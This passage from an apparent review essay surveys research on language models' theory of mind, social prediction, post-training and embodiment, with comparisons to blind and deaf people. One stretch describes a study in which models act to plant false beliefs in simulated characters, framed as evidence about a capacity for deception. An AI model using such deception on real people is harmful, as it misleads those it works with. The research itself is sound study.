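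They also used DynToM, a test in which people's beliefs, feelings and intentions change from scene to scene. Even when given a table of the correct mental states, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 22.0% of the questions correctly, and the best of their three models answered 42.2%. The models seem to have had trouble reasoning about how one state leads to another, since the table already gave them the states themselves.

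Unused knowledge explains most of the gap on SimpleToM for the larger models, while small ones probably also lack some of the knowledge. Saxena and colleagues tested models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They don't claim to have settled the question for those models, and they leave open what happens in larger ones.

### From predicting to acting

Even the applied questions in SimpleToM are about what somebody else will do. Riemer and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that nearly all theory-of-mind tests share this limitation. They distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting another person's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting your own behaviour to that person. If your opponent at rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, predicting that she will play it again shows literal theory of mind, and playing paper shows functional theory of mind.

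Language models can predict a partner's moves well and still respond badly, or respond well while predicting badly. Riemer and colleagues found this when they had models play simple games against partners with very simple strategies. In each game, players pick from a few moves and a table gives the payoffs. A player can respond well without good predictions by noticing, for example, that paper keeps winning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as the literal–functional gap. It resembles the gap Ryle described between stating the rules of a skill and having the skill.

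Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested functional theory of mind with a reversed Sally-Anne test, in which the model plays Anne and has to make Sally believe something. The model can move objects, put them in containers, change their state, and send characters in and out of rooms. It can't persuade characters by talking to them, which is a separate skill. For instance, to make Liam wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, a model could bring Liam into the room, put the clock in the cupboard, send Liam out, and then remove the clock. Harder goals combine up to three such tasks, or concern what one character believes about another's beliefs.

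The 600 tasks covered 120 goals, each in five settings (a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception). GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of them and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. The other models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. On false beliefs, the human participants' results were close to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

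The tasks were divided among the 40 participants, so each task had only one human attempt. Participants had first passed two easy versions, so they weren't a random sample of the public. They also dragged objects around a screen while the models worked in text, and it is unclear whether this difference favoured the people or the models.

People's results varied less between settings than any model's, including GPT-5's. The hotel and hospital versions differ only in the names of things, so a planner that understood the underlying problem should do equally well in both. Muchovej and colleagues found a more severe form of this inconsistency when they swapped fruit for films.

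Slater and colleagues also turned each task into questions about a finished story, so that they could compare knowing with doing directly. On goals that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer the questions. A fall from an 80% chance to a 33% chance, for example, is a drop of that size. GPT-5, the strongest model, showed no clear difference on this test, though on SimpleToM it had a gap of 34 points between recognising what people know and predicting what they will do. One likely reason for the contrast is that Slater and colleagues told the models which beliefs to produce, so no model could overlook that beliefs mattered.

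All the models, like the people, were better at giving characters true beliefs than false ones, because false beliefs are harder to produce. To give Liam a true belief, you only have to show him something, but to deceive him, you also have to keep him from seeing what happens next. Slater and colleagues call the result a good sign for safety, since deception depends on false beliefs, but it isn't evidence that the models were reluctant to deceive. The characters were also easy to deceive because they only watched. A real person who was repeatedly sent out of the room would eventually become suspicious.

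If theory of mind is useful in practice, improving it should make a model better to talk to. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested this on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B using four published methods. Two of them instruct the model, either to imagine what might happen next and reflect on it or to take the other person's perspective. The other two train the model further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, and the researchers could apply these two only to Llama. The methods raised both models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

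They did not reliably help in conversations where a simulated user needed something done. On problems in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, overall accuracy changed by between +0.25 and −1.76 points, and no gain was statistically significant. Results for writing code and editing documents were just as mixed. These results may reflect the choice of tasks more than the value of theory of mind, since a model has little to work out about the beliefs of someone who wants the answer to a physics question.

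Emotional support is a fairer test, and the methods did help GPT-4o with it. Its average rating in simulated counselling conversations rose from 7.37 to as much as 7.58, with clear gains in listening and empathy. Llama improved a little when instructed to take the other person's perspective, but both kinds of training lowered its ratings for ethical conduct by up to 0.40 points.

Finally, 100 people each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as pressure at university or a crisis at work, and discussed it with several versions of one of the models. In each of three rounds, they ranked the replies without knowing which version had written them. Of the four versions of GPT-4o, the most popular came first 29.1% of the time and the unmodified one 21.9%, but the overall differences in ranking were too small to distinguish from chance. Gong and colleagues suggest that the improvements were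 too slight for people to notice, and that people wanted different things from the conversation. One participant who was sleeping badly needed a wider range of things to try, but none of the versions, including the top-ranked one, inferred this.

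## How much of the ability comes from text, and how much from later training?

Almost all the models in these tests had gone through post-training, so their scores don't show how much they had learned from text. The simplest way to find out is to test a base model, which has only learned to predict text, alongside the assistant its developers made from it.

### Before and after post-training

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, did this with 13 pairs of models. They combined 20 datasets of people's opinions, moral choices, gambles and reactions to jokes, and had each model predict what percentage of a group would choose each answer. A score of 100 means the predicted percentages are exactly right, and 0 means they are as far off as an equal split between the answers. Suppose 70% of people say yes and the rest say no. An equal split is off by 20 points. A model that predicts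 60% yes is off by 10 points, so it scores 50. A model that predicts 100% yes is off by 30 points, so it scores −50.

Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, assistants generally did better than base models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after post-training. Small models often got worse after post-training, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 assistant scored −21.4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had the highest score of the 45 models tested, at 40.8.

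Post-training helped most when people agreed with each other, adding up to 40 points where nearly everyone gave the same answer. The gain shrank as opinion became more divided, and became a loss at a level of disagreement equivalent to about a 76% to 24% split on a yes-or-no question. So post-training should make a model better at predicting whether people mind being burgled, but worse at predicting how a town divides over a bypass.

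Hu and colleagues estimate that post-training directly adds 6.5 points to the average score but subtracts 1.7 by making the model's answers less varied. The direct gain probably comes from the model following the instructions better.

How the models are asked also matters. For base models, the researchers used the probability the model gave to each option. They asked the assistants to state percentages, because the assistants' own answer probabilities were much less accurate. An assistant can therefore still estimate fairly well how opinion divides, even if it gives the same answer every time it plays a member of the public. Asking it for percentages is a better way to get that estimate than polling a thousand copies of it.

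*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports a less favourable result for post-training. In three model families with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the ordinary assistants matched the distribution of human answers less closely than the base models did on every task. SimBench used larger models, which may explain some of the difference. But another form of post-training, designed to preserve variety, matched or beat the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The loss of variety therefore comes from the way developers usually do post-training, and they could avoid it.

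Assistant models also give less varied answers than base models when they write freely. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B answer 200 questions ten times each, then grouped similar answers. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the assistant's into 3.58. The comparison somewhat overstates the base model's variety, because the grouping relied on shared pairs of words, so two phrasings of the same idea could count as different answers. Greater variety can also come with lower quality. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the assistant, but the assistant's answers scored 5.95 times as high for quality.

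### Why rewarding the preferred answer narrows the range

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the disagreement in its training text. If 60% of the letters in a local paper support a bypass and 40% oppose it, a model that predicted them perfectly would generate letters for and against in the same proportions.

Training on human ratings rewards something else. Say that 60% of raters approve of a reply supporting the bypass and 40% approve of one opposing it. If the model supports the bypass with probability *q*, its average reward is

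0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The model's reward is highest when *q* is 1, which means it never opposes the bypass, even though four in ten raters would have liked it to.

Developers usually soften this with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The best probability for a reply *y* is then

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

where *p* is the base model's probability, *r* is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the 60–40 split becomes about 92–8. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the original split, but the model would also learn less from the ratings. Hu and colleagues add that this kind of training tends to concentrate on one high-scoring type of reply and neglect others that raters would also accept.

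This is sensible for an assistant. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg wants a good answer, not a random sample of what people have written on the subject. It is a problem only when someone uses the assistant as a stand-in for the public.

### Centaur and ten million choices

Developers can instead train a model on records of what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out as text. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each record covers one participant's whole session, with the instructions followed by every choice and its result. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow best in each of two gardens by planting some and seeing how many points they earn.

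The researchers built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a base model. They left its parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained the new parameters to predict the participants' choices, ignoring errors on the rest of the text. The training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

In the main test, Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and predicted the choices of the other 10%. It was also tested on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101. The table gives the average −ln *p* penalty for the choice each person actually made, so lower is better. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists developed for particular kinds of experiment.

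| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to choose from instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from Psych-101 | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

On new participants, these penalties correspond to a typical probability for the right choice of 64% from Centaur, 57% from the specialised models and 56% from Llama. Llama's figure is the best evidence of what text contributes, because Llama had no extra training on experiments. It nearly matched the specialised models, which are formulas that the researchers had fitted to other participants in the same experiments. With the extra training, Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one experiment. The training helped less on logical reasoning, where it raised the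 typical probability from 15% to 19%.

### Can Centaur answer without the question?

When Llama and Centaur predict a person's choice, they are given that person's earlier choices, and people often repeat themselves. If someone has pressed J eight times in a row, J is a good guess for the ninth, even if you don't know what J does. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still beat the specialised models when Xie and Zhu told it nothing about the task, and it did worse than those models on some other tasks when the history of choices was removed.

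Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and altered the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each choice and its result. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose J. Centaur continued to predict the participants' real choices, and again beat the specialised models on all four.
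- They removed everything except the choices themselves. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. In an email to Live Science, Ding compared the model to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers.

The last alteration is the strongest evidence for this, because a list of key presses doesn't reveal what the task was. The other two are less convincing. Without its instructions, the garden experiment still contains lines about how many points a tree would have earned, which are enough to work out the task. And the participants never saw the order to choose J, so a program predicting their choices should ignore it. Liu and Ding also acknowledge that Centaur predicted people better with the original instructions than with any of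 the altered versions, so it must make some use of the instructions.

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, but their original paper includes a relevant result. They had Centaur play a game in which it chose between two options with uncertain rewards, and it averaged 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8. It used only its own earlier choices, so it couldn't have done this by copying a real participant's habits. But Psych-101 includes that game, so the result doesn't show what Centaur would do in an unfamiliar one.

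SimBench is a better test of that. Centaur scored 8.5 on it, while the same Llama model with ordinary post-training scored 16.6. Both improved on the base model. Centaur kept more of the base model's variety on questions that divide people, while the post-trained Llama did better on questions where people agree. So training on ten million choices, mostly from laboratory tasks, taught the model less about surveys and moral dilemmas than general training as an assistant did.

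A good description of the task may also partly replace training on behaviour. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models information about the structure of the spaceship task. Without special training on the task, these models came close to Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

Da Pelo and colleagues also object to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind. A program can match people's choices without making them in the way people do. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. The difference matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants an explanation, but it matters for prediction only when circumstances change and the shortcut stops working. For example, eight presses of J in a row are a poor guide to the ninth choice if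 J has just started to cost money.

### Training on social science experiments

Kolluri and colleagues used data closer to the survey experiments in the *Nature* study. Their collection, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments on representative samples of Americans. They trained models on 170 of the experiments to predict each person's answer from demographic details, the experimental condition and the question. They kept the other 40 experiments for testing.

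In the abstract of the conference version, Kolluri and colleagues report that this training improved Qwen2.5-14B's predictions on unseen studies by 36%. Another version of the paper gives 26%, along with the figures behind it. The measure is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, training reduced this distance from 0.205 to 0.151.

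| Prediction for unseen studies | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly along the scale | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, told to reason first | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o with five example answers | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after training | 0.151 |
| Resampling the real answers | 0.125 |

The starting model did no better than spreading the answers evenly, so it was easy to improve on. The trained model's distance from the real answers was only about 6% shorter than that of GPT-4o given a few examples. Still, it closed about two-thirds of the gap between an even spread and resampling the real answers, which is good for a small model predicting studies it had never seen.

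Qwen had already gone through ordinary post-training, so some of the gain may come from restoring variety that post-training had removed. Its accuracy at predicting individuals' answers fell from 72.9% to 69.5%, as one would expect if it had started to vary its answers without learning much more about which people give which answers. When Kolluri and colleagues used a different method that rewards telling people apart, individual accuracy rose to 74.0%, but the distribution of its answers improved much less.

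Kolluri and colleagues report an even larger gain, 71%, when a smaller model trained on some conditions of an experiment and then predicted people's answers in the others. But most experimental messages change people's answers only slightly, so answers in a new condition usually resemble those in the old ones. A rule that copied the old answers might also do well, and the researchers don't compare their model with such a rule.

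### Instructions drawn from theory

Data on behaviour can also improve predictions without further training. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) used a small amount of data to choose GPT-4o's instructions.

They started with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. The obvious request is 20. If you expect your opponent to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, and if you expect her to have thought of that, you should ask for 18. In an earlier experiment with 108 students, 62% asked for 17 or 18. GPT-4o played 1,000 games and asked for 19 in 87% of them.

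One theory of such games is that people differ in how many steps ahead they think. Manning and Horton wrote ten instructions for the model, most of them based on this theory. One was to vary between thinking one, two and three steps ahead. The researchers then calculated which mixture of the ten best matched the students' choices. This mixture reduced the mismatch, where 0 is a perfect match, from 2.7 to 0.3. It also reduced the mismatch in two versions of the game with different payoffs, from 0.93 to 0.15 in one and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the other.

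Instructions that had nothing to do with the theory failed. When Manning and Horton used historical figures, the best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar, and it was hardly better than GPT-4o with no special instructions. They also told ten simulated players each to always pick a particular number. The right mixture of these players matched the students perfectly on one version of the game but did worse than ordinary GPT-4o on the other two.

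Manning and Horton next tested the theory-based mixture on games that nobody had played before. In four of these, with 955 online participants, it reduced the error by 53% to 73%. They then combined different rules to define 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as ordinary GPT-4o did, and 1.38 times as much as game theory's prediction for perfectly rational players did.

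The games were a random sample, so this result should hold across the whole set. But all of the games are related to the original one, so the result is little evidence of how a model would handle a strike or a custody dispute. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might need less help.

For this one kind of game, the experiment shows fairly clearly what GPT-4o had already learned and what it still needed from human data. It could already reason one, two or three steps ahead when told to, and apply that reasoning to new rules. It didn't play as if people varied in how far ahead they think, but data from 108 students was enough to supply the proportion of people who think each number of steps ahead.

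### Models that have read only old books

Even a modern base model isn't a clean test of what people's ordinary writing teaches, because its training text also includes psychology papers, opinion polls and conversations with other models. Models trained only on old text, such as talkie and TypewriterLM, avoid most of this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and points out that they have an advantage over a modern model told to imitate the period because they have no knowledge of later events to suppress.

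A model like this can't have read the results of a recent experiment if its training text really ends at the cutoff date. That is hard to guarantee, because libraries add modern notes to old books. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that talkie could name who was American president in 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. To check TypewriterLM for such leaks, its developers measured the probability that various models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cutoff, while the probabilities from a modern Llama model changed little over time.

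The nearest thing to evidence about people is HellaSwag, a general test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a description, often of an everyday activity. Guessing would score 25%. TypewriterLM scored 36.1% and talkie 49.8%, compared with 65.9% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than either. So old books teach a model something about what people are likely to do next. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the age of the text, because the models trained on old books also had much less text, that text was full of scanning errors, and the test describes modern life.

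Nobody seems to have published a clean test of whether a model that has read only old books can predict people's opinions or the effects of an experiment. One could work like this:

1. Train two base models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one on carefully transcribed books from before 1931 and the other on modern writing.
2. Run new experiments on people, worded so that a reader in 1930 would understand them. For instance, does a hospital raise more money by describing one patient or by giving the number it treats?
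3. Calculate each model's predictions from its probabilities, without any post-training, and compare them with a rule that always predicts no effect.
4. Give copies of both models the same post-training, using only material from before 1931, and repeat the comparison.

If the model trained on old books did nearly as well as the modern one, most of what text teaches about people's reactions would already have been in print by 1930. If both failed, the models might be too small. *Wieszcz-XIX* estimates that a million words can support a model of only about 100,000 parameters. At that rate, its collection of 3.1 billion words would support about 300 million.

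A failure by the old model alone would be the hardest result to interpret, because it could mean either that the books left something out or that people have changed since 1930. Early opinion polls could help separate these explanations. George Gallup began his national polls in 1935, so a model with a reliable 1930 cutoff could try to predict their results. If it predicted those well but did badly on people today, it would be more likely that people have changed.

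## Does a model need a body or direct experience to understand people?

Writers in every period have had bodies and could assume that their readers did too. A novelist can write that a man stubbed his toe and then snapped at his wife without explaining the connection, because readers have stubbed their own toes. A model that has learned only from text has to infer the connection from other sentences about pain and anger.

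Psychologists disagree about how much understanding depends on bodily experience. On the strongest view, people understand a word by partly re-running the perceptions and actions that go with it, so understanding "kick" requires some of the brain activity involved in kicking. The most radical form of this view gives language only a marginal role, according to *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024). A program without a body could then never understand kicking. On a more moderate view, people draw on their own experience when they have it, but can learn much of what others have experienced through language.

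*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (Ostarek and Bottini, 2021) points out that brain scans can't settle whether understanding requires bodily experience. Words for actions often activate areas of the brain that control movement, but that activity might be necessary for understanding, helpful without being necessary, or a side effect. To find out which, researchers have to look at people or programs that lack the experience and see what they get wrong.

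### Rating words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this with four models from 2023 in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. (Grounding is the link between a word and the perception or action it refers to.) They used two collections of human ratings. In one, 829 people rated words on features such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to picture they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each word through six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. Excitement, for example, was rated from 1 to 9 and smell from 0 to 5.

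The comparison covered 18 features and 4,442 words that appear in both collections, plus about 1,100 more words for the non-sensory features. ChatGPT at first replied that it had no body and couldn't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience each word.

The table gives correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. Some of the figures come from the first version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023).

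| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How exciting | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| How concrete | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| How easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Involves the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the first version, GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the non-sensory features and 0.57 for the senses and movement. But people disagree more about some features than others, so Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with each other. GPT-4 did about as well or better on all seven non-sensory features, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. None of the other three models did as well on any sense or kind of movement.

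The four senses were sight, touch, taste and sensations inside the body. The good result on the last is surprising if people understand each other's hunger and pain mainly by drawing on their own, because a model should then do badly on it. But the test is coarse, since a model can learn that people feel hunger inside the body without learning how much worse a meeting goes just before lunch.

Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4, which had trained on images, with GPT-3.5, which hadn't. The more closely a feature was related to sight, the more it tended to improve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement. It accounted for 26% when they compared two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. They take this as a sign that images help, even with related features such as touch.

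Yet GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 in many ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. So better learning from text could explain much of the improvement.

Newer results support this. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 features, including colour, touch, emotion and movement. On the sensory features, ratings from the text-only Qwen3 8B had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings. For Qwen3-VL 8B, which was also trained on images, the average was 0.30. The two models may differ in other ways, but the text-only result shows that a model can learn which words people associate with sight or touch without training on images.

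The best current models in that test nearly matched people on the senses, with correlations of 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On movement they scored only 0.39 and 0.12, and larger models in the same family were often no better than smaller ones. The test had only one question about movement, so its wording may partly explain the low scores, but Xu and colleagues had found the same weakness with different questions. They suggest that people seldom describe movements in writing, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having moved. The first explanation is reporting bias again, since people rarely mention bending their knees before sitting down.

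A little feedback from people narrows the gap considerably. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 words, then measured how closely it matched people on which words have similar sensory and movement ratings. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model improved on movement too.

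But when Wu and colleagues trained the model on sensory information in the form of questions and answers, its ratings barely improved. So part of what it learned from the ratings may have been how people fill in that kind of questionnaire, and those ratings had to come from people with bodies.

### What comes to mind unasked

Rating a word tests what information a model can give when asked for it. In the main experiments in *The Grounding Gap*, the models instead had to produce their own associations. Psychologists had earlier asked people to list properties or situations they associated with abstract words. For "retirement", one person might write "relief", "my garden" and "grandchildren", and another "pension" and "old age".

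The first experiment used 293 nouns and four properties per noun. Chlapanis and colleagues had a model sort the properties into four groups: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations between words. All 21 models listed more word associations and fewer feelings than people did.

They then checked whether the words that lead people to mention feelings, for example, also lead models to mention them. The highest average correlation across the four groups was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two panels of people. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different groups, the best score was 0.36 in the full results (0.33 in the main text), compared with a human figure of 0.91.

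Bigger models did no better. In the first experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26, both behind the small Qwen3 8B. Models also resembled each other much more than they resembled people. The results hardly changed when the researchers sorted three models' lists by hand to check the automatic sorting.

The difference seems real, but comparing 0.37 with 0.97 exaggerates it. The people in the first experiment responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations. More importantly, the human figures compare one panel's average with another's, and averaging removes most of the members' individual quirks. Averaging ten answers from one assistant may not do the same, because they may be more like one person answering ten times.

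The second experiment had about 30 people per word. If panels of that size correlate with each other at 0.91, the standard reliability formula implies that one person's list would correlate with a panel's at only about 0.48. Most of the models scored well below 0.48, but much closer to it than to 0.91.

The models in Chlapanis and colleagues' study did better on concrete words, scoring between 0.29 and 0.53, but people's answers still agreed with each other far more closely. These results don't quite support the paper's further claim that the gap is specific to abstract words.

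The most useful result is that the same models that rarely brought up feelings in one kind of test could, in the other, rate how strongly a word relates to emotion almost as people do. In two small Gemma models, the researchers also found internal features that tracked the human ratings. Artificially strengthening the feature for social life made a model mention social properties more often.

This resembles the result with Mary and the mouldy crisps, where models correctly identified what she didn't know but failed to use it. An assistant asked to plan an office move may list desks, cables and lease dates but never mention that people will be upset about losing their window, even though it will say so if asked. The word lists can't show how often this happens in practice, because the task didn't involve predicting or planning anything.

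### What blind and deaf people know

People blind or deaf from birth provide a natural test of the strong view. *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues, 2019) compared how 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people judged the similarity of pairs of verbs. The two groups' judgements of visual verbs were indistinguishable. Blind people know that peeking is briefer than staring and that a blaze is brighter than a glow.

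Sceptics can reply that blind people connect these verbs to their other senses. Sounds can also be brief or intense, and staring takes effort that you can feel in your face. This reply is harder to make about colour, because nobody can hear or touch it.

Blind people often don't know the usual colours of animals, but some have normal knowledge of which colours resemble each other. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind and sighted adults have much the same understanding of how colour works. For instance, blind people know that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, while two cars could be any colour. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), they also know why two bananas are likely to match.

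When people judge how similar colours are, brain scans show the similarities in a visual area for sighted people and in areas associated with language for blind people. This suggests that blind people do not attach colours to private experiences in the way that a blind man described by John Locke did when he thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Ostarek and Bottini conclude that re-running perceptions is probably not strictly necessary for understanding, but they are more cautious about whether it helps.

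A body or direct experience probably does help sometimes. In *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, Dutriaux and Bottini (2025) had 25 blind and 25 sighted people memorise phrases with their hands either on a table or behind their backs. Both groups remembered phrases like "to take a guitar" less well when their hands had been behind them. The researchers expected the same effect for phrases like "to see a guitar" in blind people, who explore objects by touch. As they predicted, posture affected memory for those phrases only in the blind group, but blind people remembered them better when their hands had been behind their backs.

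People born without hands have spent their lives watching other people use theirs. They understand and remember these hand movements about as well as anyone else, although one study found that their short-term memory for them was worse.

Deaf people also know a good deal about sound. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which deaf signers felt sounds as vibrations and described 95% of them in American Sign Language. But words for things a person can't perceive may take longer to learn. In the same paper, 36 blind toddlers said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted toddlers with vocabularies of the same size.

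The remaining differences between blind and sighted adults are mostly in the details. Blind and sighted people agree that elephants are bigger than bears, but in one study only the sighted judged bears to be bigger than cows. In *Lack of Visual Experience Affects Multimodal Language Production*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2023) played recordings of someone walking, running or limping to or from a door or a lift. Blind listeners said more than sighted ones about where the person went and less about how she moved. This is one of the few areas where both blind people and language models seem weak, though describing a limp is a very different task from rating a noun.

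*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Like the models that listed so few feelings, they could state the facts but didn't use them to organise things. Perhaps knowledge that comes only from other people's words is easier to recall on request than to use without prompting. That would explain both results, but it is a guess based on two very different kinds of learner.

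The comparison with models is limited because someone blind from birth has still been hungry, tired and embarrassed. She learned to talk from people who responded to her, and she found out when she misunderstood them. A text-only model has had none of these experiences and relies instead on an enormous amount of text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read. Blind and deaf people therefore show that language can make up for a missing sense, but not that it would be enough for someone with no senses at all.

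### Does reading teach people about people?

Blind people learn about colour from the conversation of people who can see it, and a reader might similarly learn about minds from novelists. Kidd and Castano (2013) tested this in *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*. Participants read a few pages of literary fiction, popular fiction or non-fiction, or nothing, and then took tests of social understanding. In the main test, they looked at 36 photographs of eyes and chose which of four words described what each person was thinking or feeling. In the first experiment, readers of literary fiction scored about half a standard deviation higher than readers of non-fiction, which would be a remarkable effect for one short story.

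The finding didn't replicate well. Panero and colleagues (2016) combined data on 792 people from several attempts to repeat it, and readers of literary fiction did no better. Kidd and Castano objected that many of those participants hadn't read the texts properly. Camerer and colleagues (2018) then repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples. One of these was Kidd and Castano's first experiment, and they found no effect in it either.

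Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018) pooled 14 experiments in *Fiction Reading Has a Small Positive Impact on Social Cognition*. They estimated that reading fiction improved social cognition by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with reading non-fiction or nothing. On the eyes test, that is less than one extra right answer. If you picked one person who had just read fiction and one who hadn't, the fiction reader would score higher about 54% of the time.

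Panero and colleagues found that people who have read a lot of fiction over their lives tend to score higher on tests of understanding other people. But this may be because people who are good at understanding others enjoy novels more.

The experiments count against the idea that fiction has a special power to train social skill, but they don't show that text contains little about people. An adult who picks up a short story has already had tens of thousands of conversations, so a few more pages can't add much. A model starts with nothing, so its first million novels may teach it a great deal. The experiments also measured social skill with photographs of eyes, which is an odd way to test what someone has learned from reading.

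### What a transcript leaves out

If you ask a friend whether she is coming on Saturday and she says "sure" at once, she probably is. If she says it after two seconds, while looking at her phone, she may well not be. A transcript would contain the same word in both cases. People usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so a two-second pause is very noticeable.

Transcripts also leave out tone, glances and whatever the speakers can both see. A reader can't tell what "Not that one" refers to without knowing what the speaker was pointing at. These are all parts of what Cheng and Cotterell call the context *C*, and they often settle what the speaker meant. A novelist will mention a pause if it matters to the plot, but most transcripts of real conversations don't record pauses.

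In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave false-belief tests to children aged 7 to 10. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the size of the difference depended on the children's verbal ability. One possible reason, discussed in *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* (2020), is that blind children can't learn about other people by watching their faces and movements.

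*Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) found that blind and sighted adults were equally able to reason about minds, including about what one person thinks another believes, but came to different conclusions about what people in natural conversations intended, felt and believed. Sak-Wernicka attributes this difference to the information that blind people miss during a conversation. A model might likewise reason well about people in general but misjudge the person it is talking to because nobody has told it that she rolled her eyes.

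Current models can process images, and many can process audio. Tests of how well they interpret people have had mixed results. In *GPT-4o Reads the Mind in the Eyes*, Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the same kind of test that the fiction researchers used, and it did better than people. It did worse than people when the photographs were upside down, which suggests that it wasn't processing faces quite as people do. Its training data also probably included descriptions of the test, since psychologists have used it for decades.

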